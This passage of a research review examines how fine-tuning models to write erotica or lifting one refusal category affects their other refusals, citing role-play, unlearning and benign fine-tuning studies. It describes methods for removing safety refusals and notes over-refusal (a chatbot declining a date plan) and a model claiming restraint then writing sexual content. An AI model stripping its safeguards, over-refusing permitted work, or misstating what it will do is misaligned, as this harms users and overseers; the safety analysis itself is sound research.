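Role-play gives better evidence about refusals. Developers sometimes want the character as well as the content, as xAI did with the companion characters for its model Grok. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on dialogue in the voice of a different character. They then measured refusals on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

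The average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, but the drop varied widely between characters. The copy playing Freddy Krueger, the murderer in a series of horror films, refused 23.5% of the requests, and the one playing Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The copies playing Stephen Hawking and Queen Catherine refused 88.9% and 94%.

This is probably the best evidence for the persona view, because the form of the training was the same for every character. Even the model trained on Queen Catherine refused about four points less than the original, so fine-tuning itself seems to do some damage, but it can hardly account for the 75-point drop in the model trained on Freddy Krueger. But the training data differed in more than the speaker's identity, since a villain's lines contain more threats and cruelty. The result suggests that, for a model meant to write erotica,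 a considerate lover would be a much safer character to train on than a brutal one, even if the scenes were equally explicit.

Role-play may also change a model less deeply than emergent misalignment. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared the two on the same model with equal numbers of examples. Training on harmful material shifted the model's internal representation of what is true considerably more than training on a character did. The paper concludes that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

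Zhao and colleagues developed a remedy called Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning, or SaRFT. It looks for the training lines that threaten safety most, and these differ from one character to another. For each line y in reply to a prompt x, it calculates two scores:

s_role = log [π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_ref is the original model's probability for the line, π_role is its probability when instructions describe the character, and π_unsafe is its probability when the instructions also call for unsafe behaviour. If s_unsafe is larger than s_role, SaRFT counts the line as harmful. Suppose a line has a log-probability of −40 in the original model, −36 with the character's description and −33 with the unsafe instructions. Then s_role is 4 and s_unsafe is 7, so the line counts as harmful. Because π_ref is the same in both scores, it cancels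 out, and a line counts as harmful whenever the unsafe instructions make it more likely than the character's description alone does.

SaRFT does not delete the harmful lines. The model trains on everything, but with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour on those lines:

L = L_CE + λ L_KL

L_CE is the ordinary loss for imitating the character. L_KL measures how far the model's probabilities on the harmful lines have drifted from the original ones, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

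Zhao and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on ten characters. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests the model refused, followed by a score for the quality of its role-play.

| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 98.5 / 21.5 | 76.4 / 26.6 | 92.5 / 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0 / 18.8 | 88.2 / 26.4 | 98.2 / 26.3 |
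| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4 / 19.9 | 93.1 / 28.6 | 96.1 / 28.7 |

SaRFT recovered about three-quarters of the lost refusals in Llama, nine-tenths in Qwen and just under half in Gemma, with almost no loss in role-play quality. A model can therefore speak as a different character and still keep most of its refusals, which counts against any strong version of the persona view.

Much of the penalty's benefit does not depend on which lines it protects. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to randomly chosen lines, Llama refused 87.3% of the requests, so about two-thirds of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning came from keeping the model close to its original behaviour on any part of the data. The share of harmful lines also does not fully explain the differences between characters. SaRFT marked 41% of Gaston's lines as harmful and 40% of Freddy Krueger's, yet after ordinary fine-tuning the model refused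 nearly twice as many requests when playing Gaston.

### Writing stories about other people

Erotica is usually fiction, and a model that writes a story on request is narrating. Perhaps its own character should therefore stay the same, just as a novelist can write about a murderer without becoming one. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this with stories about ordinary people who help one another. In every training example, a user asks for a story and the model writes one that is several hundred words long.

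Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which a knowledgeable character gives advice. In 100 of them, the person being advised turns rude, and the adviser responds with subtly harmful suggestions. The researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations about subjects such as medicine and home safety. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with a rude user.

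The model absorbed even attitudes that the characters never stated. The researchers wrote stories in which a character gives good advice about spreadsheets while their body language hints that they enjoy or dislike the work. They fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on these stories, then asked it to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after stories about people who liked such work, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories about people who disliked it.

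The researchers trained the model on stories in which helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another. In later conversations, the model showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit 10%. When the model was instructed to be dismissive, the pattern reversed. It had evidently learned both habits and associated each with a type of person.

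Training a model to write fiction can therefore still change its character. But the results suggest that an obvious villain in an erotic story would affect the assistant less than a kind, helpful character who ignores other people's limits. *Story Imprinting* did not involve sexual stories or measure refusals of harmful requests, and it used thousands of generated stories with the same trait in the same type of character. A varied collection of erotica might have no such consistent pattern.

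### Spillover without a change of character

Models can lose refusals for reasons unrelated to the character they play. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that open models with up to 8 billion parameters shifted markedly from refusing harmful requests to complying with them after each was fine-tuned on 5,000 real customer support messages about bookings. Playing a booking clerk would not be expected to make a model more willing to help with malware, so the training must have weakened refusals in some other way. If a model trained on erotica loses refusals, a developer can attribute to the new character only the loss beyond what equally long training on dull text would cause.

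*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) offers another explanation that doesn't involve personas. The researchers fine-tuned models on behaviour that was right in its original setting, then tested them in settings where the same behaviour was wrong. In tests on gender equality, the rate of misaligned replies rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29–51% afterwards. In tests on privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 12–31%. A model that learns to write whatever scene an adult asks for could likewise become more willing to comply with requests it should refuse, while its character stays the same.

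The two explanations lead to different precautions. If the problem is the character, the developer should choose stories whose narrator and characters are decent people, and if it is confusion between contexts, the developer should make the context unmistakable. Some evidence suggests that a clear context also confines a bad character. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained models on harmful medical advice that always appeared with a particular formatting instruction. The models gave misaligned replies on many subjects when the instruction was present and behaved normally without it.

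A developer could try the same with erotica by training the model to write it only when a marker shows that an adult has switched on an explicit mode. Any change of character might then stay within that mode. The change would still matter there because the same adult could also ask for malware, so the model would need training examples of refusing such requests with the marker present.

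## The view that the hard part is the line between permitted and forbidden sexual content

A fourth view is that the main difficulty is distinguishing the explicit stories a developer wants to permit from those the model must still refuse. No company wants a model to write every kind of sexual content, so this problem would remain even if a developer lifted the refusal of erotica and the model still refused malware requests and kept its old character.

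A model that refuses all sexual content only has to recognise the topic. Once the developer permits sexual stories about adults, the model has to distinguish them correctly from stories about children, and make similar distinctions about consent, real people and the law. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider (2025) that a company that draws no hard line at unpleasant material will have "a more complex problem with more gray areas". The article was about xAI, some of whose workers said they had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

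### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's first rule was simple: "Don't respond with NSFW content". The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024), a campaign group, quotes it from the May 2024 Model Spec and objects that OpenAI was already considering whether to relax it.

In February 2025 OpenAI replaced the rule with three tiers, which Mowshowitz summarises in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The prohibited tier contains only sexual content involving minors, which the model may not even translate or edit when a user supplies it. The restricted tier covers dangerous information and sensitive personal data, which the model may transform but not produce. The sensitive tier covers erotica and gore, which the model may write in appropriate contexts. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI described the change as a move away from "AI paternalism".

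Whether a model should write an explicit scene now depends on context, some of which is missing from the request. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the rules at the top, and the document's red lines include a ban on helping to create child sexual abuse material. Next come OpenAI's own instructions, which can vary with the user's age, then those of outside developers, and then those of users. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Whether it is right to answer a request can now depend on who makes it. According to the October 2025 Spec, a model running inside another company's application cannot determine whether it has a separate end user, let alone how old that user is.

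The October 2026 Spec probably did not make a major change to OpenAI's treatment of erotica. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, and none of the headings in that comparison concerns sexual content. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same, though the overriding rules now put more emphasis on obeying the law and protecting private information.

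The Model Spec describes how models should behave, while a separate document governs what people may do with them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, contain no general ban on erotica for adults. They do forbid

- sexualising anyone under 18, including in material that is only partly AI-generated
- sexual role-play involving minors, and exposing minors to sexual content
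- sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content
- using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic.

Some of these rules are unclear about many cases. The ban on "sexual violence" clearly covers using the service to threaten or plan an assault, but it is less clear whether it covers a serious novel in which a character is raped. The rule about likenesses might not apply to an explicit story about a film star if the story is plainly labelled as fiction, though the ban on non-consensual intimate content might. A company can leave such cases to its reviewers, but a model has to reply to each request at once.

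Models also don't always follow the rules they have. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The tests cover every part of the Spec that deals with text, so the score for sexual content alone may be quite different. OpenAI also has protections besides refusal, such as a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, which it released in November 2026 and announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

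### How the errors add up

An invented example shows why extra conditions matter. Suppose a model has to check four things before it writes an explicit story: that the characters are adults, that they consent, that none of them is a real person, and that the user is an adult. It gets each check right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent. It then answers a permitted request only if all four checks come out right, which has a probability of

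0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

so it wrongly refuses about 11.5% of permitted requests. A request that breaks exactly one rule gets an answer if the model misses that violation and judges the other three conditions correctly:

0.03 × 0.97³ ≈ 0.027

If 1% of a million requests are forbidden, the model answers about 270 of them and refuses about 114,000 permitted ones. A model that refused every explicit request it recognised, and recognised 99.9% of them, would answer only 10 of the forbidden requests but refuse nearly all the permitted ones.

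The arithmetic shows that each added condition mostly increases wrongful refusals, so a cautious permission may frustrate the adults it was meant for. It also shows that the number of forbidden stories the model writes depends on how well it makes the hardest judgement. That judgement is probably about age or consent, and is certainly harder than recognising that a request is sexual. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a vague request makes several checks difficult at once.

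### Where four chatbots drew the line

*Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025) compared how chatbots handle increasingly explicit requests. In April and May 2025, Lai gave 20 prompts to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, with five prompts at each of four levels, from romantic conversation to graphic description. Lai scored each reply from 0, for an outright refusal, to 4, for a direct or strongly implied description of sexual activity. A score of 1 meant a polite refusal that offered something else.

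Claude refused all 20 prompts, including a request to plan a romantic date. GPT-4o went along with the romantic prompts and redirected the more explicit ones to milder content. Gemini answered the first two levels in detail, gave mixed replies at the third and refused everything at the fourth. DeepSeek answered some third-level prompts and refused others that were equally explicit. It also sometimes said it would keep things respectful and then wrote the sexual content anyway.

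The paper gives all four scores for two of the prompts.

| Prompt | Claude | GPT-4o | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One from level 2 (mildly suggestive) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| One from level 3 (explicit) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

This broadly fits the view that partial permission is the hard part. The model with a blanket refusal was perfectly consistent, and Gemini was consistent at both ends of the scale but not in between. The table also shows that the line fell in very different places across the four models. Two declined the mildly suggestive prompt, and the other two got the highest possible score on it.

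The evidence about DeepSeek is less reliable than it looks. The table gives its reply to the level 3 prompt a score of 1, which means a polite refusal, but Lai quotes the same reply as an example of explicit engagement. For another level 3 prompt, Lai quotes two different replies, one as a flat refusal and one as a refusal followed by sexual content. The model may have replied differently on different occasions, which would itself be a kind of inconsistency, or the paper may contain errors. Either would affect the results, because there are only five prompts per level.

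A bigger limitation is that Lai varied only how explicit the requests were. OpenAI's rules for adults depend less on explicitness than on who is in the scene, whether those people consented and who is reading, so a very mild scene can break the rules while a graphic one follows them. In Lai's sample prompts, the user also addresses the chatbot as a romantic partner. Claude may have refused partly to avoid playing that role, since its standard reply did offer help with other creative writing.

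### Teaching a boundary inside a topic

The best experiment on drawing a line within a category concerns politics. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that refuses to write propaganda or targeted political persuasion but still answers factual questions about the same election. An ideal model would always refuse the first kind of request and never refuse other political requests. A real model's probability of refusing changes more gradually across the line, so it also refuses some harmless requests.

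They started with Qwen3-8B, which refused only 9.47% of the harmful political requests. To make training data, they instructed the model to refuse such requests and used a second model to check that it had. The first attempt failed for about a fifth of the requests, and dropping those might have removed the hardest cases. They tried again with repeated attempts and stronger instructions, which left only 0.2% without a refusal.

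After training on these refusals alone, the model refused 84.75% of harmful political requests, and unsafe replies on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, compared with 2% before. XSTest is not about politics, so training the model to refuse propaganda had also made it refuse unrelated harmless requests. The shared-mechanism view predicts this kind of spillover. A developer can therefore have trouble both drawing the line and keeping other refusals unchanged.

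Adding harmless examples reduced the damage, and the reduction was larger when the model had written the answers itself. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless requests, either with answers from an outside dataset or with answers written by Qwen. Over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% with the outside answers and 5.2% with Qwen's own. They could not fully separate the effect of who wrote the answers from the effect of checking them, since a second model had checked only Qwen's.

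To teach the model the boundary itself, they had a generator turn harmful training requests into pairs of new ones on the same subject, one still harmful and one harmless, so that the main difference was what the user wanted to do. Training on the harmful requests used the ordinary loss, which makes a refusal more likely, while training on the harmless ones penalised any drift from the original model's replies, much as Zhao and colleagues did to protect refusals during role-play training.

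López-Ávila and colleagues tested the result on 1,539 new pairs, comparing models trained with and without about 5,000 of the harmless halves.

| | Without harmless halves | With harmless halves |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals (harmless side) | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Correct refusals (harmful side) | 91.88% | 87.72% |

A model that simply became more lenient would also refuse less on both sides. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise, offers a way to separate leniency from better judgement:

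d′ = z(correct refusals) − z(wrongful refusals)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Becoming more or less strict moves both terms together and leaves d′ unchanged. d′ is 1.40 − (−0.44) = 1.84 without the harmless halves and 1.16 − (−1.73) = 2.89 with them, so the model did get better at telling the two sides apart.

Whether the model became good enough depends on how serious an error is. The number of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose by half, from 125 to 189, although the drop in correct refusals looks small. A company might happily accept that for political persuasion in return for 443 fewer wrongful refusals, but it could not for sexual content involving minors. If the normal curve holds, a developer could make the improved model strict enough to catch 99.9% of harmful requests near the line, but it would then refuse about 58% of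 the harmless ones there. That figure is an extrapolation well beyond what the experiment measured, and most requests for erotica are probably nowhere near the line. Still, this trade-off could be one reason for a company to rely on several safeguards for its most serious prohibitions.

The experiment also added refusals, while lifting a category removes them. Qwen began by answering most political requests and had to learn exceptions, whereas a model that refuses all erotica has to learn when to answer. The likely error also changes from refusing permitted requests to answering forbidden ones. The same remedy might work in reverse, with permitted stories paired with forbidden requests that the model continues to refuse, but López-Ávila and colleagues did not try this. They tested one topic and used one model for most of their experiments.

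### What the training stories contain

Those researchers could generate whatever examples they needed on both sides of their line. A developer who fine-tunes on existing erotica has less control over the training data. Large collections of sexual writing from the web usually include stories about coercion, real celebrities and underage characters. Training on these stories as examples of good replies teaches the model to write forbidden content and to ignore distinctions it will later need to make.

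A small share of harmful stories may be enough to matter, since 100 among 6,000 changed the model's advice in *Story Imprinting*. Fiction that treats coercion as romantic could similarly change how a model handles consent, even in stories where the user never asked for coercion, but nobody seems to have tested this.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators that were released in 2022 and trained on different data. For one of them, DALL-E 2, OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data, kept the model on its own servers, and filtered both requests and results. Researchers later got it to produce some sexual images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make intimate images of particular people.

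Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on a loosely filtered collection of web images that contained a substantial amount of pornography and some child sexual abuse material. It then released the model for anyone to download, with a filter for sexual images that users could switch off. Modified versions soon became effective tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent.

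The two companies also made opposite choices about releasing their models, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of the data. If Stability AI had filtered its data but still released its model, users could have trained it further on sexual images, as many did anyway. Kamachee and colleagues therefore blame a combination of unfiltered data, weak safeguards and open release. The case is still relevant to text, because filtering the data limits a model's ability to produce sexual content as well as its tendency to do so.

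Clean training data would not be enough to prevent forbidden content, because models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained only on stories about consenting adults may still be able to write the same kind of scene about characters who are not consenting adults, so it has to keep refusing those requests. Sorting the data is also harder than it was for DALL-E 2, where OpenAI could filter out sexual images as a class. A developer who wants a model to write erotica has to sort stories by age, consent and the use of real people. The model will have to make the same judgements later, but the developer can make them slowly and ask people to read the doubtful cases.

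## How far other refusals fall when one category is lifted

The most direct test of these views is to remove a finished model's refusals in one category and measure its refusals in the others. Several groups have tried this, mostly with categories other than sexual content.

### Lifting cybersecurity or safety

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues at Amazon (2025) ran the experiment on two open 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Qwen, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*. They lifted refusals in either cybersecurity or safety and measured refusals in seven categories before and after. "Safety" here means physical safety, including requests for help making a bomb. Their main method trained each model to make its own past refusals in the chosen category less likely, without showing it any harmful answers.

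Lifting cybersecurity refusals in Mistral cut the refusal rate in that category from 67% to 6%. Safety refusals also fell, from 94% to 64%. The bias score fell only from 96.5% to 94.5%, and no other category changed by more than about six points.

Lifting safety refusals did far more damage. Mistral's safety refusals fell from 94% to 37%, and its cybersecurity refusals from 67% to 10%, almost as low as when cybersecurity was the target. The bias score dropped from 96.5% to 39.5%, and refusals of requests that threaten someone's privacy from 28% to 9.5%.

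Qwen showed a similar pattern, though lifting cybersecurity refusals removed fewer of its safety refusals. The table gives its scores in percent. The last column shows a second attempt at lifting safety refusals, this time with retain data.

| Category measured | Before | Cybersecurity lifted | Safety lifted | Safety lifted, with retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 93 | 10 | 13 | 55 |
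| Safety | 98 | 91 | 18 | 16 |
| Bias | 100 | 94.5 | 62 | 70 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 100 | 71 | 83 |
| Medical and legal | 42 | 42 | 33 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 32 | 32 | 25 | 25 |
| Sensitive content | 35 | 25 | 7 | 12 |

Percentage points are a poor way to compare these drops, because a category that starts at 94% has further to fall than one that starts at 28%. Log-odds, the scale used earlier for the burglar and the lost key, partly correct for this. When training targeted Mistral's cybersecurity refusals, they fell from 67% to 6%, a drop of about 3.5 in log-odds. Its safety refusals dropped by 2.2, or 0.63 times as much, and its bias score by only 0.14 times as much. When training targeted safety instead, cybersecurity moved 0.88 times as far as safety, and bias, which nobody meant to change, moved 1.13 times as far. The similarity of 0.6 invented for the earlier example is close to the 0.63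 measured here, but badly wrong for other pairs.

The bias score reflects whether a second model judged each answer to be biased, not whether Mistral refused. In one example, a Muslim and a Jewish person both run from the scene of a bombing, and the model is asked who probably planted the bomb. An answer that the evidence doesn't settle the matter counted as a pass. Mistral's lower score may therefore mean that it became more prejudiced, or that it became less willing to hold back an answer and guessed where it should have admitted that it couldn't know. Toxicity was scored in the same way.

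The spillover also occurred with a different training method, when Mushtaq and colleagues fine-tuned both models on answers to requests the models used to refuse. Lifting cybersecurity refusals this way reduced safety refusals to 75% in Mistral and 83% in Qwen. Lifting safety refusals reduced the bias scores to 45% in Mistral and 34.5% in Qwen.

The study did not lift refusals of sexual content, which is an obvious gap for a developer interested in erotica. The nearest category is sensitive content, which covers nudity, violence and gore. Mistral refused only 23% of those requests to begin with and Qwen 35%, so there was little room for refusals to fall. Mistral's drop from 23% to 17% after the safety category was lifted amounts to about seven prompts, assuming the test had 114, a count inferred from the percentages. Both models are also small, and a larger one might separate the categories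 better.

### Repair with retain data

Mushtaq and colleagues then lifted safety refusals again, this time with retain data, a mixture of refusals from the other categories and ordinary harmless examples. In Mistral, this brought cybersecurity refusals back to 69.5%, slightly above the original level, while safety refusals stayed low at 41%. The bias score recovered only to 56.5%. Refusals on privacy and on medical and legal matters recovered less than half of their losses.

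Fine-tuning on answers worked much better when combined with retain data. Mistral's safety refusals fell to 28%, its bias score stayed at 96%, and no other category ended more than three points below its starting level. But its cybersecurity refusals rose from 67% to 99%, which is also spillover, and a programmer with an ordinary security question might well notice it. Qwen did less well. Its cybersecurity refusals recovered to 75%, below the original 93%, and its score on a general knowledge test ended nearly nine points below the original model's.

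These repairs are probably close to a best case, because Mushtaq and colleagues reported the best results from several proportions of retain data and took that data from the same categories they tested. A developer can't supply examples for a category nobody thought of, and the experiment doesn't show what happens to refusals in such a category.

### Why safety spread further than cybersecurity

Mushtaq and colleagues tested whether spillover is predictable by examining the original models' internal activity. For the two categories they planned to lift, they found the main direction in which activity varied across 200 prompts, then measured how closely activity on prompts from the other categories aligned with it. In Mistral, the cybersecurity direction overlapped most with safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped with prompts from every category. The spillover later followed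 the same pattern.

This suggests that a developer could check for likely spillover before training. But the comparison involves only two lifted categories, and Mushtaq and colleagues give no figure for how well overlap predicts spillover.

A simpler explanation, compatible with the first, is that the training prompts differed in variety. The cybersecurity prompts came from one collection built around code, while the safety prompts came from several general collections. A model can learn to answer one recognisable kind of request without changing much else, but when the requests vary widely, the easiest way to fit them all may be to answer more readily in general.

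Lifting refusals for erotica could affect other refusals a little or a lot. Requests for erotica are usually easy to recognise, and Park and colleagues found a strong signal for adult content in two of their three models. But erotic stories can involve violence, drugs, crime or anything else found in fiction, so a large collection of them might have an effect more like that of the safety prompts.

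### A more selective method

In *Palette*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) set out to lift refusals in single domains for professionals, such as a vaccine researcher who asks about a dangerous virus. Broadly, their training changes the model's internal activity on requests in the permitted domain and keeps it fixed on all others. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused, averaged over three runs.

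| Domain lifted | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 93.3 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| Chemistry | 7.2 | 75.2 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Biology | 87.7 | 10.1 | 97.5 | 95.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5 | 85.4 | 2.9 | 85.2 |

This is much more selective than the Amazon experiment without retain data. An older method, which intervenes while the model runs, did far worse on the same test. When Tan and colleagues used it to lift cybersecurity refusals, the model refused only 12% of biology requests and 2% of chemistry requests.

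The drop in the refusal rate understates the remaining spillover. When cybersecurity refusals were lifted, refusals of general harmful requests fell from 99.3% to 85.2%, so the share not refused rose about twentyfold, from 0.7% to 14.8%. That share matters more than the refusal rate to a company worried about its model's worst answers. Lifting chemistry refusals had its largest effect on biology, the most closely related category, and little effect on cybersecurity.

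Tan and colleagues also tested five more general domains, including sexual content. They report that refusals fell sharply in whichever domain they lifted and stayed close to the original model's elsewhere. This is the closest to a direct test of lifting refusals of explicit content, and it supports the view that careful training can lift refusals in one category without lifting them in others. However, their sexual domain consists of harmful requests, not ordinary erotica, and they lifted it as a whole, so the result doesn't show whether a model could answer some sexual requests and keep refusing others.

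The reverse experiment suggests that the categories are less separate. *C-ΔΘ* made Llama-3.1-8B stricter about crime by changing less than 5% of its parameters. The model's refusals on *SORRY-Bench*, which covers 44 categories, rose from 75% to 95%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. Many *SORRY-Bench* requests concern crime, so part of the rise was intended. But the parts of the network that mattered most for refusal were also substantially the same across categories, so some spillover is unsurprising whether refusals are being added or removed.

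### Harmless training also weakens refusals

Training on ordinary, harmless text can also weaken a model's refusals, as the customer support experiment showed, so a drop in other refusals after one category is lifted doesn't prove that lifting it caused the drop.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of measurements, covering 138 copies of eight chat models fine-tuned only on harmless data. In 84 of the copies, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After brief training on general instructions and answers, it complied with between 34% and 59%, depending on the dataset and the run.

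The effect depended heavily on the kind of training data. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusals in every model that Cao and colleagues tried it on, with a median rise in compliance of 22 points across the seven models in their main comparison. Training on arithmetic problems or medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The one exception was the model OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on arithmetic.

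Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned copies. At the end of the user's request, the classifier worked as well as before in all 138 copies, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. At the last position before the reply, however, the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the copies with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the rest. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

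So the models still detected that a request was harmful but refused less often. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by other means. Training on as few as 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that got unsafe replies from near zero to as much as 85.7%. The paper traced the failure mainly to the last layers of the network. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the reply with the opening words of a refusal halved the unsafe replies without any training.

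Both results suggest that the vulnerable step comes between detecting harm and writing the refusal. All categories of request probably pass through that step, which would explain why training on harmless material can weaken many kinds of refusal at once. Cao and colleagues note that their measurements don't establish what causes the weakening.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a much milder effect. After training on a cleaned version of Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B had an average harm score of 1.13 on one standard test, where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful help. Cao and colleagues had used the same model and nearly the same data, so the difference probably comes from how each group trained and tested the model.

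Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that some models became safer after fine-tuning. They trained four models on harmless tasks for five passes over the data. Harmful replies generally became more common in the first pass or two and then declined. One Qwen model gave harmful replies to 27% of unsafe requests before training on arithmetic and to 8% afterward.

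### Replacing refusals with answers

Some harmless data seems riskier because it trains the model to behave unlike itself. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model on the same questions with either human-written answers or answers the model had produced before training. Training on its own answers weakened the model's refusals far less. In López-Ávila and colleagues' political experiment, training on Qwen's own answers likewise caused less over-refusal.

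*Safety Offset Learning* suggests that a more specific cause is training that replaces refusals with answers. Harm scores rose most after this training, even though both the requests and the answers were harmless, and the average for Llama-3.1-8B reached 2.82. The change spread much less when the model could recognise the training requests by some superficial feature.

Lifting the refusal on erotica requires that kind of replacement. The model initially refuses to write an explicit story about two adults, even if the developer considers it harmless, and each training example teaches it to answer instead. The developer also can't train the model on its own earlier answers, because it mostly refused. We should therefore expect training on erotica to weaken other refusals more than training on recipes would, even if every story is harmless. The result about superficial features also gives some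 support to confining erotica to a clearly marked explicit mode.

### How much comes from training of any kind

To separate the two effects, researchers would need the control suggested earlier, a copy of the same model trained for just as long on material the original would readily have written.

Mushtaq and colleagues had no such control, and the choice of one could greatly change how much of the drop in refusals is attributed to lifting a category. Mistral's safety refusals fell by 30 points when cybersecurity was lifted. If a control trained on general instructions had lost 22 points, the median effect of Alpaca in Cao and colleagues' experiments, only 8 of the 30 points would come from lifting cybersecurity. All 30 points would come from it if the control had trained on arithmetic and lost nothing. For erotica, the most informative control would probably be ordinary fiction of similar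 length and style.

What the model learns to answer also matters, because training in general can't account for all of the change. Mistral's bias score stayed at 94.5% after one category was lifted but fell to 39.5% after the other was lifted with the same method. Mushtaq and colleagues chose the settings separately for each experiment, so the amount of training may have differed, but this is unlikely to explain a 55-point gap.

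The results may also differ when a company controls the whole fine-tuning process. Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the two harmless datasets that had made their open models less safe, and the model's harmfulness score went down. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning, which outsiders can't inspect.

### Judging whether a change was selective

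A developer who claims to have lifted refusals in only one category has to test the others before and after, including those that seem unrelated. Without the bias test, the Amazon study would have missed one of its largest changes. The developer also has to keep the results for each category separate. Of the safety prompts that Yuan and colleagues used for OpenAI's models, 67% were in the illicit behaviour category, so an average over all the prompts would hardly reflect a change in the "Erotic" category.

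Each test also needs enough prompts. If a model refuses a share p₁ of n prompts before training and p₂ afterwards, the standard error of the drop is approximately

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

Take the drop in Mistral's safety refusals from 94% to 64%. Mushtaq and colleagues don't give the size of their safety test, so assume 100 prompts, the stated size of their cybersecurity test. Then

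SE = √[ 0.94 × 0.06/100 + 0.64 × 0.36/100 ] ≈ 0.054

The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, or 10.5 points, so the true drop probably lies between 19 and 41 points. This calculation treats the two tests as independent. Usually both tests use the same prompts, which makes the margin somewhat narrower. It would be about 9 points if the model refused no prompt in the second test that it had answered in the first.

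That drop is clearly real for the particular copy of the model they tested, but smaller drops are less certain. Qwen's safety refusals fell from 98% to 91%, with a margin of error of 6 points on the same assumption, which only just excludes zero. Mistral's bias score fell from 96.5% to 94.5%, with a margin of 4 points based on the actual test size of 200, so that fall could easily be noise.

Small drops in the refusal rate matter when the category is serious. A fall from 98% to 96% means that the model answers twice as many forbidden requests, but distinguishing it from no change takes about 560 prompts. If a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Testing many categories also raises the risk that some will appear to change by chance. With six untouched categories and a 5% false-alarm risk in each, the chance of at least one false alarm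 is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

Using more prompts doesn't reduce variation between training runs. Two runs with identical data and settings can produce different models because they start from different random numbers. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of one Llama model this way, and the copies' harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 after the fourth pass over the data. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, three such copies typically differed by 5 points in how often they complied with harmful requests, and in one case by 26.

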